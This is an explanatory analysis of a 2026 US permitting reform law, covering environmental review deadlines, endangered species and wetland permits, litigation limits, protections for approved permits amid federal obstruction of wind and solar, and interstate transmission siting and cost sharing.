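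An agency may also ignore scientific research that appears after it announces the study. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, calls this "an extremely dangerous precedent". Normally an agency must consider everything the public submits before the comment deadline, and he sees no reason for the new rule except to keep out unfavorable evidence. Another possible reason is that a fixed cutoff stops a study from starting over with each new paper, but Congress could have set the cutoff at the comment deadline, which comes long after the announcement. The agency may still use newer research.

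Finally, an agency can reuse another agency's analysis of a different but similar project. This saves time with little downside when the project is, for example, the tenth solar farm in the same valley. But agencies may come to treat projects as similar even when their sites have different water supplies or wildlife.

### Deadlines, and what happens when an agency misses one

Congress set the main deadlines in 2023. An agency has one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an impact statement. Each period starts when the agency decides that it needs the document, tells the applicant that a right-of-way application is complete, or publishes a notice that it will prepare the document, whichever comes first. The agency can extend the deadline after consulting the developer, but only by as much time as it needs to finish.

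Developers could already sue an agency for missing a review deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress* describes this as a new right in the 2023 law. If the court agrees that the agency is late, it orders the agency to finish, normally within 90 days, but it cannot approve the project or write the study itself.

In *Congress Streamlines NEPA as Part of Debt Ceiling Package*, the law firm Steptoe expected the amendments to have a limited effect because they left some causes of delay alone. In August 2026 the EPA still gave four years as the average time for an impact statement, according to Jones (2026) in *EPA Proposal Puts NEPA Reviews On Faster Track*. That average presumably includes studies that began before 2023, so it does not prove that the deadlines failed. The EPA was proposing rules to bring the average down to two years, which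 the statute already required.

An agency could put off the 2023 deadlines, because they did not apply until officials declared an application complete or announced a study. The Act sets timelines for declaring applications complete and for deciding on them, and shorter timelines in other laws still apply. It also covers permits that need no study. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, found that the November 7 text appeared to set a one-year limit for decisions on all federal permits that need neither an assessment nor an impact statement. This would give developers whose projects qualify for a categorical exclusion a deadline they had lacked, but Earthjustice objected that the limit could reach far beyond energy and environmental law.

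The Act also puts pressure on officials in other ways. The largest permitting agencies must each have a chief environmental review and permitting officer, and a public dashboard tracks projects. If an agency cannot resolve a dispute or delay it caused, its head may not travel outside their duty station, according to the ENR and EPW Democrats. They also note that developers can use the federal district court in Washington as well as the one where the project is located.

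A developer does not get automatic approval when an agency misses a deadline. The developer has to sue, and many will hesitate to sue an agency that is still deciding on their permit. Bookbinder objects to the deadlines because faster reviews give environmental groups less time to organize against a project. This is true, though a two-year study still gives them a good deal of time.

### Endangered species

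NEPA only requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects, but the Endangered Species Act can change or stop a project. Section 7 requires each federal agency to ensure that anything it approves is not likely to jeopardize a protected species. The agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. For example, the Interior Department would consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about the desert tortoise before approving a solar farm in the Mojave Desert. A formal consultation normally lasts up to 135 days and ends in a biological opinion, which can require changes such as fencing or a different layout.

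The Act sets a new timeline for these consultations and separate rules for projects inside existing rights-of-way. Its largest change is to let states conduct the consultations, which until now only the two federal services could do. Bookbinder notes that the Interior Department can give a state this role based on its "current or future" capability, so a state might qualify before it has hired any biologists. He predicts that species protection will go unenforced in states that do not believe in it.

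The sponsors added two safeguards in November. A developer can choose to consult the federal service even in a state that has taken over that role, and Interior must take the role back from a state that does the job badly. The first safeguard helps developers more than wildlife, since a developer would presumably use it only where the state was slow or strict. How well the second works depends on how closely Interior monitors the states.

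The law's separate ban on killing or harming protected animals remains. But a biological opinion can also shield a project from that ban if the developer follows its terms, so who writes the opinion affects both protections. Law360's *Species Protections May Differ By State Under Senate Bill* adds that some of the changes may slow development. For instance, a power line through three states could need opinions from two states and a federal service, each with different conditions.

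### Filling wetlands and streams

Anyone who wants to put soil, rock or concrete into protected waters needs a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The Army Corps of Engineers issues most of these permits. Fewer sites have needed one since 2023, when the Supreme Court limited the law's coverage of wetlands to those with a continuous surface connection to larger waters.

The Corps issues two main kinds of permit. For an individual permit, it examines a single project, considers less damaging alternatives and usually requires the developer to restore wetlands elsewhere. A general permit approves a class of similar work in advance, so a project that meets the conditions can often begin within weeks. The Corps has about 60 general permits, according to Bookbinder, for work ranging from mooring buoys to cranberry farming. Many cap the loss of wetland at half an acre. Each separate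 water crossing on a pipeline usually counts as its own project, so a long pipeline can qualify even if its total effect is large.

The Act makes general permits last ten years instead of five. It also requires the Corps to keep some of them in place, including those for oil and gas pipelines, roads and railways, stormwater works and, since the November changes, the restoration of aquatic habitats. Pipeline companies had reason to want this after a 2020 case over Keystone XL, in which a federal judge in Montana blocked the use of the pipeline permit because the Corps had not consulted on endangered species when renewing it.

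Bookbinder also points out that the Corps can consider a narrower range of effects when it writes a general permit. The Corps will review each permit half as often as before.

The EPA can separately prohibit filling at a site, and it has sometimes done so after the Corps had already issued a permit. The Act limits the period in which the EPA can use this power. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary by a conservative clean energy group that supported the bill, lists "retroactive vetoes" among the fears that the bill would remove. Wastewater discharge permits, which power plants need if they return cooling water to a river, now last ten years instead of five. The Act also sets new rules for state certification of water quality.

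### Geothermal, hydropower and mining

Geothermal plants use heat from deep underground, and many of the best American sites are on federal land in the West. A developer there may need separate federal approvals to explore, lease, drill and build, and each can require its own review. The Act excludes some early test wells from further study, removes the federal permit requirement for geothermal work on certain land, and creates an ombudsman and a task force to deal with delays.

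The Act also sets a 60-day limit for decisions on drilling applications and stops lawsuits from delaying them. An earlier House bill on the same subject, the Geothermal Energy Opportunity Act, started its 60 days only after the agency had finished all the reviews that other laws require. If the Act's limit works the same way, it cuts waiting time after the reviews but doesn't shorten the reviews themselves.

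The hydropower rules are more modest. FERC licenses most dams that the federal government does not own, for up to 50 years at a time, and other agencies can attach conditions, such as protections for fish. The Act addresses those conditions, very small turbines that sit in flowing water, and maintenance and temporary changes at existing dams. It also calls for work to identify and remove market barriers to hydropower. These provisions will probably help owners of existing dams more than developers of large new ones.

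The Act's mining provisions deal with mill sites, which are plots of public land without valuable minerals where a company processes ore or leaves waste rock. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the planned Rosemont copper mine in Arizona because the company planned to put waste on mining claims where it had not shown that valuable minerals existed. Mining companies then asked Congress for a clear right to use such land. A failed 2024 Senate permitting bill had a section with the same name as the Act's. That bill would have allowed as many five-acre mill sites as a mine reasonably needed.

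### A gas plant and a solar farm

Two hypothetical projects show how the review schedule changes. The first is the gas plant described above, which would fill three acres of wetland and run a power line through a national forest. The fill exceeds the half-acre limit for a general permit, and the agencies decide to prepare an environmental assessment. The second project, a solar farm on federal land in Nevada, needs an environmental impact statement. Only the Interior Department has to approve it, so there is no need to choose a lead agency.

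The table shows months from a complete application if each agency uses all the time it has. "Before" means the rules as amended in 2023.

| Step | Gas plant, before | Gas plant, under the Act | Solar farm, before | Solar farm, under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency chosen | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Study finished | Month 15 | Month 15 | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Time to sue over the study ends | Month 87 | Month 20 | Month 96 | Month 29 |

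On this schedule the Act does not shorten either study. The large change is that opponents now have 150 days to sue afterward, instead of six years. The practical difference is smaller than those numbers suggest, since Bookbinder says that plaintiffs always try to file as quickly as possible.

Agencies often miss their deadlines. If the solar study took four years, which the EPA gives as the average, it would end in month 48. But the developer could sue in month 24. If the court took six months to rule and then gave Interior 90 days, the study would end in month 33. The 2023 law already allowed the developer to sue.

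The Act could help the solar farm most before month 0, because a deadline for declaring an application complete would at least give the developer something to enforce. Abigail Ross Hopper of the Solar Energy Industries Association complained that Interior had created "68 new layers of red tape" and that nearly all solar applications were disappearing inside the department, Manufacturing Dive reported. Gas projects did not have this problem. In April 2025, Interior announced emergency procedures to finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28 for energy sources that included gas, geothermal and hydropower, but not wind or solar.

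The gas developer could get approval faster by redesigning the site. If the plant fills less than half an acre of wetland, it may qualify for a general permit, and the Corps would have about 45 days to object. If the power line can run new wires on existing towers, the exclusion for reconductoring may cover the forest crossing. The developer could then have both approvals within months, without an individual study.

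## What happens after a permit is issued?

A developer who holds every federal permit can still lose the project if opponents persuade a judge to cancel an approval or if the government withdraws one. The Act makes both much harder. Democrats refused to make a deal without the limits on the government's power to withdraw approvals.

### New rules for NEPA lawsuits

NEPA had no lawsuit rules of its own. Opponents sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law for challenging decisions by federal agencies, and generally had six years to do it. The Act replaces that route with special rules for NEPA cases. Joule Post's account of the signed law gives the deadline, the comment requirement and the limit on remedies, and Bookbinder's memo on the September bill supplies most of the other details:

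| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Six years in most cases | 150 days |
| Who may sue | Anyone the decision harms, over any issue that someone raised in comments | Only people who commented, and only over issues they raised themselves |
| First court | Usually a district court | A federal appeals court |
| Standard of review | Substantial deference to the agency, under *Seven County* | The same, now written into NEPA |
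| If the study is inadequate | The judge can cancel the approval or leave it in place during repairs | The judge can only send the study back to the agency |
| Construction during repairs | The judge can stop it | It can continue, because the permit stays in effect |

The shorter deadline is probably the least important change. Bookbinder thinks 150 days is more than enough for a group that has followed the review, and starting a case in an appeals court takes only a one-page petition. The six-year limit never applied to some of the largest projects. Opponents of an interstate gas pipeline, for instance, have 60 days to go to court after FERC rules on their rehearing request.

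Bookbinder objects more to the rule that people may sue only over issues they raised in their own comments. Suppose a rancher comments on the noise from a planned power plant and a fishing club comments on damage to a stream. If the agency answers the club badly and the club cannot afford a lawyer, the rancher cannot sue over the stream. Courts have normally allowed such suits because the agency had a chance to respond to the issue, whoever raised it. The September bill also required plaintiffs to show "direct harm" without defining the phrase, and Bookbinder expects conservative judges to read it narrowly. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats, the comment requirement does not apply to projects whose comment periods came before the Act, which will exempt many of the suits filed over the next year or so.

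Moving cases to the appeals courts removes one round of litigation, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* caution that results may not come faster. The November changes assign NEPA cases about gas pipelines and other projects under FERC's main statutes to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., and most other NEPA cases to the appeals court for the project's region. The Washington court ruled against FERC over the Florida pipeline in 2017 and later against the Utah railway, so the sponsors did not simply choose the court most favorable to developers.

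### What happens when the study is bad

Developers feared that a judge would vacate, or cancel, their approval. Construction then had to stop while the agency redid its work, and a company with idle crews and loans to repay might give up. Now a judge who finds a NEPA study inadequate can only remand it, or send it back for correction. The September bill also barred judges from halting work early in a case because of a NEPA violation. They could still do so under another law, but only if the plaintiff showed a "substantial likelihood" of winning.

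Critics say this leaves NEPA with no force. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, says NEPA is virtually impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies, especially against officials who act in bad faith. In Bookbinder's example, an agency could write a two-page impact statement finding that a coal plant in the middle of a poor neighborhood would do no significant harm. At worst, a court would tell the agency to do more work, and the company could keep building in the meantime.

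Actual outcomes may change less. Bookbinder concedes that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA errors, because the agency usually reaches the same decision after fixing the study. The Supreme Court encouraged that reluctance in *Seven County*. But the possibility of cancellation gave agencies a reason to be careful and gave developers a reason to want careful agencies. ClearPath Action described the bill's court rules as consistent with *Seven County*. That is true of the deference standard, but the Act goes further on remedies, because the justices left judges able to cancel an approval where a better study might have changed the decision.

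A corrected study could also come too late to affect the permit. Bookbinder pointed out in October that the bill's permit protections would presumably stop the agency from changing the permit even if the new study revealed serious harm. In November, the sponsors partly addressed this by letting agencies act in response to a court decision, rather than only on a direct order. An agency that wanted to change the permit would now have an argument for doing so, but it would not be required to.

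Opponents will presumably rely more on other statutes, but parts of those are narrower too. Bookbinder writes that if the Army Corps of Engineers issues a wetland permit that violates the Clean Water Act, a court can order a remedy only for an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment.

### The campaign against wind and solar

Trump's administration has blocked renewable projects at every stage. Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can’t Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) reports that it has revoked permits, such as the one for the Lava Ridge wind farm in Idaho, refused to issue new ones, and tried to stop construction of offshore wind farms that had all their permits. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended five such wind farms in the Atlantic, citing national security, but judges later let work resume. According to IFP's *How to create real permitting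 certainty*, Whitehouse and Heinrich broke off the permitting talks over the treatment of offshore wind.

On land, officials mostly stopped projects by leaving requests for review unanswered. The Pentagon reviews tall wind turbines, including those on private land, to make sure they do not interfere with radar or flight paths. Plumer and Halper (2026) report in *Trump to Sign Bill That Could Curb His Attacks on Wind* that the Pentagon essentially halted these reviews in April 2026 and kept delaying them after a court ordered it to lift the freeze. More than 300 wind projects were still waiting when Trump signed the Act.

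Interior has delayed routine approvals for wind and solar since the summer of 2025. This affects most such projects on public land, and many on private land that need federal advice about wetlands or endangered species. The developer Arevon says it is ready to build Blue Jeans, a large solar and battery project on private land near an old coal plant in Indiana, but it is waiting for the Corps and the Fish and Wildlife Service. *How to get a renewable energy project permitted under Trump* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that some solar developers had begun to get permits by June 2026, though progress was still very slow. The two methods that worked were suing and finding a Republican politician to champion the project.

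House members from both parties had drafted bills to protect permits. The FREEDOM Act would set deadlines for agencies and ban revoking permits for fully approved projects. Another bill, the CERTAIN Act, was meant to inform the wider talks, according to *Bipartisan House lawmakers unveil permit certainty bill* (Brugger, 2026).

The Senate wrote the protections to apply to all technologies because Democratic presidents had blocked projects too. Travis Annatoyn, an Interior Department lawyer under President Biden, told Heatmap that the bill was "clearly looking backwards" at five to ten years of cases in which officials delayed or revoked permits.

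### Projects that hold all their permits

The Act most strongly protects projects that already have every federal permit they need for construction or operation. An agency may not take new action to revoke, suspend, reopen or materially change such a project's permit if the permit was in effect on or after November 6, 2026. The Act presumably does not protect a permit that the administration canceled before that date, such as Lava Ridge's.

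The rule covers all kinds of projects with non-federal sponsors, as Earthjustice notes, so it could protect a mine or a highway as well as a power plant. "Permit" includes any variance or finding that a project needs to be built or to operate. The bill's sponsors changed a project's "full" capacity to "normal" capacity in the text, probably so that an ordinary limit on output would not count as interference.

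An agency can still act against a permit on certain grounds, and the November changes widened them:

- A court decision calls for it.
- The project threatens harm that is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate", including harm to human health or the environment. The agency's response must deal narrowly with that harm.
- The agency acts under "any applicable law or regulation".

Earthjustice objects that the harm exception is too strict, because a plant that slowly raises cancer rates does not cause immediate harm. The last exception would leave little of the protection if courts read it literally, because agencies nearly always act under some law. A narrow reading may add almost nothing to the other grounds. Earthjustice expects courts to reject the literal reading, but only after a lot of litigation.

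The sponsors probably added the clause to fix a mistake. Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) had reported that the September bill would exempt fully permitted projects from future regulations, which lawyers took to be an accident. Bookbinder thinks the amended version still does this. He calls it the worst part of the bill, since a company could keep polluting under an old permit after Congress or an agency tightened the rules for everyone else. His reading may be too pessimistic, since it gives the new exception very little effect. But wind developers have reason to worry about the broad reading of the exception, because Interior claimed to be acting under existing law when it suspended the five offshore wind farms.

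If an agency revokes or suspends a permit, the developer can sue in the federal district court where the project is located or in the one in Washington, D.C. The judge can block the agency's action and award damages, with additional damages if the developer proves bad faith. The September bill included a demanding standard of proof, "clear and convincing evidence", but the sponsors removed it. Bookbinder reads the law as requiring the agency to prove that one of the exceptions applies.

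Under a special rule, if an agency has already tried to stop a project and a court has protected it, the agency must get a court order before taking any further action against it. The Atlantic wind farms closely fit this description. Plumer and Halper report that the Act could make it extremely difficult for the administration to keep interfering with the five that are under construction or operating.

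The protection also covers permits that an agency should never have issued. Earthjustice warns that a later administration could not reopen an approval just because it found the approval illegal. It would need a court decision, and since the government cannot sue itself, someone else would have to bring the case within the deadline. Some federal authorizations are not final decisions that courts can review, so nobody could challenge them.

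### Projects still waiting

This protection does not cover a wind farm that lacks even one required federal approval, however many other permits it holds. The Act lets developers of such projects bring two kinds of lawsuit, but it does not order agencies to approve the projects.

The simpler kind of lawsuit is over unreasonable delay. Developers could already sue over delay under older law, and the Act adds deadlines that are easier to enforce.

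The other is new and deals with agencies that treat one type of project worse than others. A developer can show that an agency is issuing fewer permits for that type than it used to, or that it has a pattern of denying them in bad faith. The government can then offer a lawful reason for the pattern. Damages are 50 to 100 percent of the project's expected construction cost, according to Plumer and Halper. For a wind farm that would cost $500 million to build, damages would be $250 million to $500 million.

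Such awards could tempt a company that never meant to build. Heatmap reported a fear, which it called hypothetical, that a developer might deliberately cause a delay to win a payout. The November text addresses this risk by requiring proof that the government acted in bad faith and limiting the remedy to applicants who can prove they can carry out the project.

The sponsors also lengthened the comparison period from five years to ten, a change that matters more as time passes. If the period runs back from the date of the claim, a claim filed at the start of 2029 would compare the agency's record with the years 2019 to 2028, which include all four Biden years. A five-year period would have included only one of them, and the rate during Trump's freeze would have become the baseline. Earthjustice welcomed the change but noted that a second administration with the same policies could still shift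 the baseline. If it did, a later president who wanted to approve fewer gas projects might face claims from gas developers.

### The offshore wind buyouts

The administration has paid offshore wind companies nearly $4 billion in settlements to give up their leases. A lease from the Interior Department gives a developer the right to seek permits for an area of seabed. Whitehouse said the deals also required the companies to invest in fossil fuels instead, ABC News reported.

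Whitehouse said a provision would end these buyouts, and he probably meant the settlement conditions in the permit certainty rules. A court must approve any settlement, and the money must go toward building the disputed project, which rules out payments to abandon it. A related change applies to claims of unequal treatment paid from the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury account that pays court awards and settlements against the government without a new vote in Congress. The fund can pay these claims only under a court order or a court-approved settlement. Earthjustice supported this change because it makes it harder for officials and a friendly developer to stage a lawsuit and settle it.

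These conditions may not cover every buyout. The construction requirement is part of the rules for fully permitted projects, and a company that has only a lease may have no claim under those rules. The administration might then try to settle a dispute over the lease under older law. A separate section of the Act on offshore energy may close this gap, and courts may also be suspicious of a deal that so plainly defeats the purpose of the new rules. In any case, the Act does not revive projects that companies have already abandoned.

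### Can the Act bind an unwilling agency?

Around November 9, when Trump said he would not approve wind turbines, his administration quietly cleared 41 wind farms that the Pentagon had held up for months. The projects had finished their reviews and needed only an official's signature. Many people took the approvals as a gesture to win Democratic votes. The delay shows how easily an official can stop a project by not signing.

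The White House did not tell Plumer and Halper whether it would speed up wind and solar approvals under the Act. Its spokeswoman instead promised refineries, pipelines, power plants and roads. Trump signed the Act at the headquarters of the Interior Department, which has many of the delayed solar applications. In *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, Portuondo (2026) expects Trump and the Democrats who supported the Act to fight over which projects benefit.

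The Act probably binds the administration when a project has all its permits. A judge can easily see that an agency has suspended a permit, and can order the agency to end the suspension. Judges were already doing this for offshore wind before the Act. The Act strengthens the developer's case and adds damages as a remedy.

The government could get around the rule by losing a lawsuit on purpose. Legal Planet's *Permit Certainty* described how, under the House's SPEED Act, the government could settle with a project's opponents and accept a court order revoking the permit. The Act's exception for court decisions might allow something similar. But a court can no longer cancel a permit because of a poor NEPA study, so the opponents would need a claim under another law and a judge willing to accept the arrangement. This is a realistic risk because the administration has worked closely with opponents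 of offshore wind before.

Developers still waiting for permits are in a much weaker position. They can start filing the new lawsuits six to nine months after the Act, depending on the type of delay, or roughly between June and September 2027. That leaves 16 to 19 months of Trump's term for a trial and any appeals. The Pentagon's delays after a court order also suggest that winning in court may not bring a prompt permit.

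Damages may not change the administration's behavior. Taxpayers would pay them, and an administration that has already paid to get rid of offshore wind may be willing to spend more. Bookbinder predicts instead that agencies will be too afraid of billion-dollar penalties to change or revoke any permit. He may be right about an ordinary agency considering a stricter pollution limit, but his prediction seems less likely to hold for officials whose president has told them to stop wind power.

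Some developers will not sue. Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms*, written about earlier proposals, points out that lawsuits take time and that many companies have other projects before the same agencies, which could retaliate. But industry groups told Plumer and Halper that they expect companies to go to court if the delays continue, because some could go out of business without their permits. Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, a renewable energy trade group, expects projects to move much faster under the Act but said it "could well take the courts to force the administration forward".

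The Pentagon can show its intentions well before any of those cases begin. Industry groups say that about 50 more of the waiting wind projects raise no national security concerns, and that officials could approve them easily.

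## Who now plans and approves major power lines?

A fully permitted wind farm earns nothing until a power line connects it to customers, and the line is often harder to get approved than the wind farm. Under the Act, states still decide first on routes, but FERC can intervene when a state blocks a major interstate line or fails to decide within a year. Regional planners must also plan with neighboring regions, and federal rules guide who pays for the lines.

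The transmission section was the least disputed part of the bill. *Why Everyone Loves BAAJA's Transmission Section* (Heatmap News, 2026) quotes praise for it from the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and John Podesta, a former climate adviser to President Biden, all of whom criticized other sections. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) calls it the most ambitious attempt in decades to speed up high-voltage lines.

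### Why lines between regions rarely get built

Neighboring regions gain from trading power because their weather differs. During the freeze of February 2021, grid operators in the central states imported large amounts of electricity from the east, while Texas, which has few links to its neighbors, cut power to millions of homes. The Niskanen Center's *Evidence-based recommendations for overcoming barriers to federal transmission permitting* cites estimates that the country needs three to four times its current transmission capacity within 30 years. Yet annual investment in large lines fell between 2010 and 2020.

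Each state along a proposed power line's route can normally block it, and state utility commissions mainly consider what the line would do for their own residents. The Grain Belt Express, a proposed line of about 800 miles, would carry Kansas wind power across Missouri and Illinois to Indiana. Missouri's commission rejected it in 2015, finding that the burden on landowners outweighed the benefit to the state. The commission rejected it again in 2017, then approved it in 2019.

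Planning stops at regional borders too. RMI's *Building a Bigger Grid for PJM* describes how PJM, the largest grid operator, chooses its lines. PJM forecasts demand and plant closures, invites developers to propose solutions, and sends a shortlist to its board. The developer asks the states for a route only after the board approves the project. A line into the next region must also satisfy that region's planners, who use different forecasts and count benefits differently. These lines have often had to pass a joint test and then each region's own test, and very few have passed all three tests.

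Paying for new lines is also a problem. Electricity on an ordinary network spreads over every available path, so a utility can benefit from a new line without signing a contract for it. Each region therefore has a reason to wait for its neighbor to pay.

A line can fail on any one of these points. Gretchen Kershaw of the consultancy Grid Strategies told St. John that the Act, unlike earlier reforms, deals with planning, permits and payment together.

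### The backstop that never worked

Congress gave FERC backstop siting power in 2005, two years after a blackout hit some 50 million people in the Northeast and Canada. The Energy Department first had to designate a "national interest" corridor, an area where a shortage of lines was hurting consumers. If a state then withheld approval for a line inside the corridor, FERC could issue the permit itself, as Winston & Strawn's *Will the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Accelerate Transmission Development* explains.

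Two appeals courts made FERC's power to overrule states unusable within six years. In 2009 the court in Richmond, Virginia, ruled in a case brought by the Piedmont Environmental Council that a state which denies an application has not "withheld" approval. FERC could therefore overrule a state that failed to act on an application, but not one that rejected it. In 2011 the court in San Francisco threw out the only two corridors the Energy Department had designated, because the department had neither consulted the states properly nor studied the environmental effects.

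The 2021 infrastructure law fixed the first problem by letting FERC act after a state denial. Marten Law's *Federal climate initiatives aim to speed siting of transmission lines* says that this removed the state veto. But the change applied only inside corridors, and none were left. Winston & Strawn correctly thought a sudden acceleration was unlikely. At the end of 2024, the Energy Department was still considering three candidate corridors, and FERC had not issued any backstop permits.

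FERC had meanwhile written new procedures for using this power in a 2024 rule. Writing for the advocacy group Earthjustice, McGrath welcomed the rule in *FERC Finalized New “Backstop” Rule for Federal Permitting of Transmission Lines* but complained that it did not clearly require FERC to study a line's effect on the climate. The rule also kept a delay that mattered to developers, who had to give a state a full year before FERC would begin its own work. FERC had proposed to start while the state was still deciding, but dropped the idea after states objected.

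### A federal permit when a state stalls

DiGangi (2026), in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*, reported that the September bill abolished the corridors and let FERC permit a line when that serves the public interest. The bill replaced the corridors with eligibility criteria for the line itself, according to *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank. This may be the most important change to siting, since the old federal power failed largely for lack of a valid corridor.

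The sponsors meant the law to cover major interstate lines, which typically run at 345 to 765 kilovolts. Authority over the shorter lines that a utility builds inside its own territory should stay with the states.

The developer still applies to each state. If a state has neither approved nor denied the line after a year, the developer can turn to FERC, St. John reports. The developer can presumably still do so after a denial, as has been the case since 2021. Camacho and Tamborrino (2026), in *Congress notched the permitting reform win*, write that FERC can sometimes override state governments' decisions.

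FERC no longer has to wait for the state's year to end before starting its own review. The sponsors' fact sheet, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*, says that federal and state reviews can run at the same time. Suppose FERC needs two years, the legal limit for an environmental impact statement. If the state doesn't act, a developer would wait three years for a federal permit under the 2024 rule, but only two if both reviews start together.

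State regulators have long disliked parallel reviews because their staff and residents have to argue the same case in two places. They also say they know the land better and answer to the people who live on it. Some Democrats shared the concern. *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (DiGangi, 2026) lists changes to state and tribal authority among their reasons for opposing the bill.

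Supporters of federal approval usually reply that a state commission, however well it knows the land, has little reason to count benefits outside the state. Congress accepted that argument for interstate gas pipelines. FERC approves their routes, and since 1947 their builders have been able to take land under federal law. It is hard to see why a power line across the same farm should face a stricter test. Duplicate hearings are a real drawback, but a state can mostly avoid them by deciding within the year.

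### What happens to the landowner

A developer first tries to buy an easement, the right to build and maintain a line across someone's property. The owner keeps the land and can usually farm around the towers, but cannot build beneath the wires. If the developer and owner cannot agree, a developer with a FERC permit can ask a court to grant the easement by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. The owner gets fair market value, including any loss in the value of the remaining land.

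Since 2021, FERC has also had to find that the developer made a good-faith effort to engage with landowners early. These protections predate the Act. The Act affects landowners mostly by allowing more lines to get a federal permit.

Most states already let utilities take land for power lines by eminent domain, but under the Act owners lose the chance to stop a line by persuading their own state commission, as Missouri's farmers did twice. Market value also leaves out much of what owners object to, such as the view from the house or having to steer machinery around towers for decades. Supporters answer that a few hundred owners should not be able to deny cheaper power to millions of people. That is a good argument for letting the line go ahead, but a much weaker one for paying only market value. A developer that wants to avoid a fight can offer more.

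### Planning across regional borders

In 2024 FERC issued Order 1920, its most demanding rule on regional planning. Planners must look at least 20 years ahead and test several plausible futures, with different assumptions about demand, fuel prices and plant closures. They must also count seven kinds of benefit, including cheaper generation, lower losses on the wires, fewer outages in extreme weather and savings on other equipment the region would otherwise need. Before the order, many regions looked about ten years ahead and approved lines mainly to fix specific reliability problems.

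Order 1920 did much less for lines between regions, requiring planners to share information and coordinate. Lala reports that the September bill required planners to develop joint plans for these lines. The bill also required the Energy Department to study grid congestion and allowed it to designate areas for public financing, so something like the old corridors remains as a way to fund lines.

A duty set by statute is harder to undo than one set by a FERC order. States and utilities had challenged Order 1920 in court, and in 2024 judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A later commission could also have rewritten the order. Lala considers the added legal protection for FERC the most important feature of the transmission title.

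But planning a line does not guarantee that it gets built. An earlier proposal, the Big Wires Act, would have gone further by requiring each region to be able to exchange a minimum amount of power with its neighbors, set at 30 percent, according to a list of bills kept by ACEG (2026), a coalition that campaigns for more transmission. Under a duty to plan, two regions could still conclude that neither needs new lines. Much depends on how strictly FERC writes the rules and checks the results.

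Utilities have their own reasons to be wary, because a regulated utility earns a return on what it builds and can often build local lines with little outside review and no competitors. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) lists inefficient utility investment among the problems the bill was meant to address. DiGangi reported that the September bill also eliminated the federal right of first refusal, which gives the local utility the first chance to build a new line in its territory.

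Utilities defend that right by arguing that they must keep the system running and can start work without months of bidding. Independent developers say that competition lowers the price. Both may be right, and if so, bidding makes the most sense for large lines, where a modest percentage saving is worth the delay. Several states have similar laws, which a change in federal rules would presumably leave in place.

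### Dividing the bill by benefit

The principle for deciding who pays for new lines comes from a 2009 appeals court ruling on PJM. FERC had let PJM spread the cost of its largest new lines over all its utilities in proportion to their sales. Utilities in Illinois objected that lines in the east did little for them, and the court agreed that FERC needed a plausible reason to think each utility's share roughly matched its benefit. FERC later adopted this as a general rule and added that those who get no benefit don't have to pay. It also barred regions from charging a neighboring region unless that region agreed.

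The result of the rule depends on what counts as a benefit. Over its life, a hypothetical $2 billion line between two regions saves region A $3 billion in fuel. It saves region B only $200 million in fuel, but also prevents $800 million in blackout losses there.

| Benefits counted | Region A pays | Region B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel savings only | $1.875 billion | $125 million |
| Fuel savings and avoided blackouts | $1.5 billion | $500 million |

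Region B's share quadruples even though the line is the same. Region B will therefore argue that the blackouts are speculative, and Region A will argue that preventing them is the whole point of the line. When payments between regions were voluntary, Region B could also refuse to pay.

Lala writes that the September bill set up a federal framework for dividing these costs. FERC should now be much better able to settle the matter when two regions cannot agree. Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called cost sharing "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in DiGangi's *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks* (2026). He hoped it would lead regions to collaborate instead of blaming each other. According to the same article, the provisions would make "some folks uncomfortable".

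North Dakota's two senators and its one representative sponsored the FAIR Act, which would stop planners from charging a state's customers for a line unless the state's officials had expressly consented. In 2025, regulators from North Dakota and four other states also asked FERC to undo the cost sharing for about $22 billion of lines planned by MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. They argued that MISO had exaggerated the lines' benefits and that customers in their states would pay for other states' clean energy policies.

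Requiring state consent would protect customers from inflated estimates of a line's benefits, but it would also bring back the original problem, because a state that can use a line without paying for it has a strong reason to withhold consent. A better safeguard is for FERC to test the estimates in public, which is more important because the Act relies so heavily on measured benefits. Greenline Insights' *Grid and Economic Impacts of Interconnection and Transmission Reform* estimates that more lines between regions and faster connections could together cut grid costs outside Texas by roughly $125 billion through 2040.

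These rules are for lines that many customers share. The Act has separate rules for the equipment that a data center makes necessary.

### Getting more out of the wires that exist

New lines take years even when a state is willing, so the law also requires grid-enhancing technologies, under a rule that FERC will write, according to the sponsors' fact sheet. These are devices and programs that let existing lines carry more power.

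A wire heats up as it carries more current, which makes it stretch and sag. Operators traditionally set a fixed limit on current by assuming a hot day with little wind. With *dynamic line ratings*, they use sensors and weather data to track the wire's actual temperature, and on a cool, windy day they can often raise the limit by 10 percent or more. This suits wind power well because the wind that turns the turbines also cools the wires.

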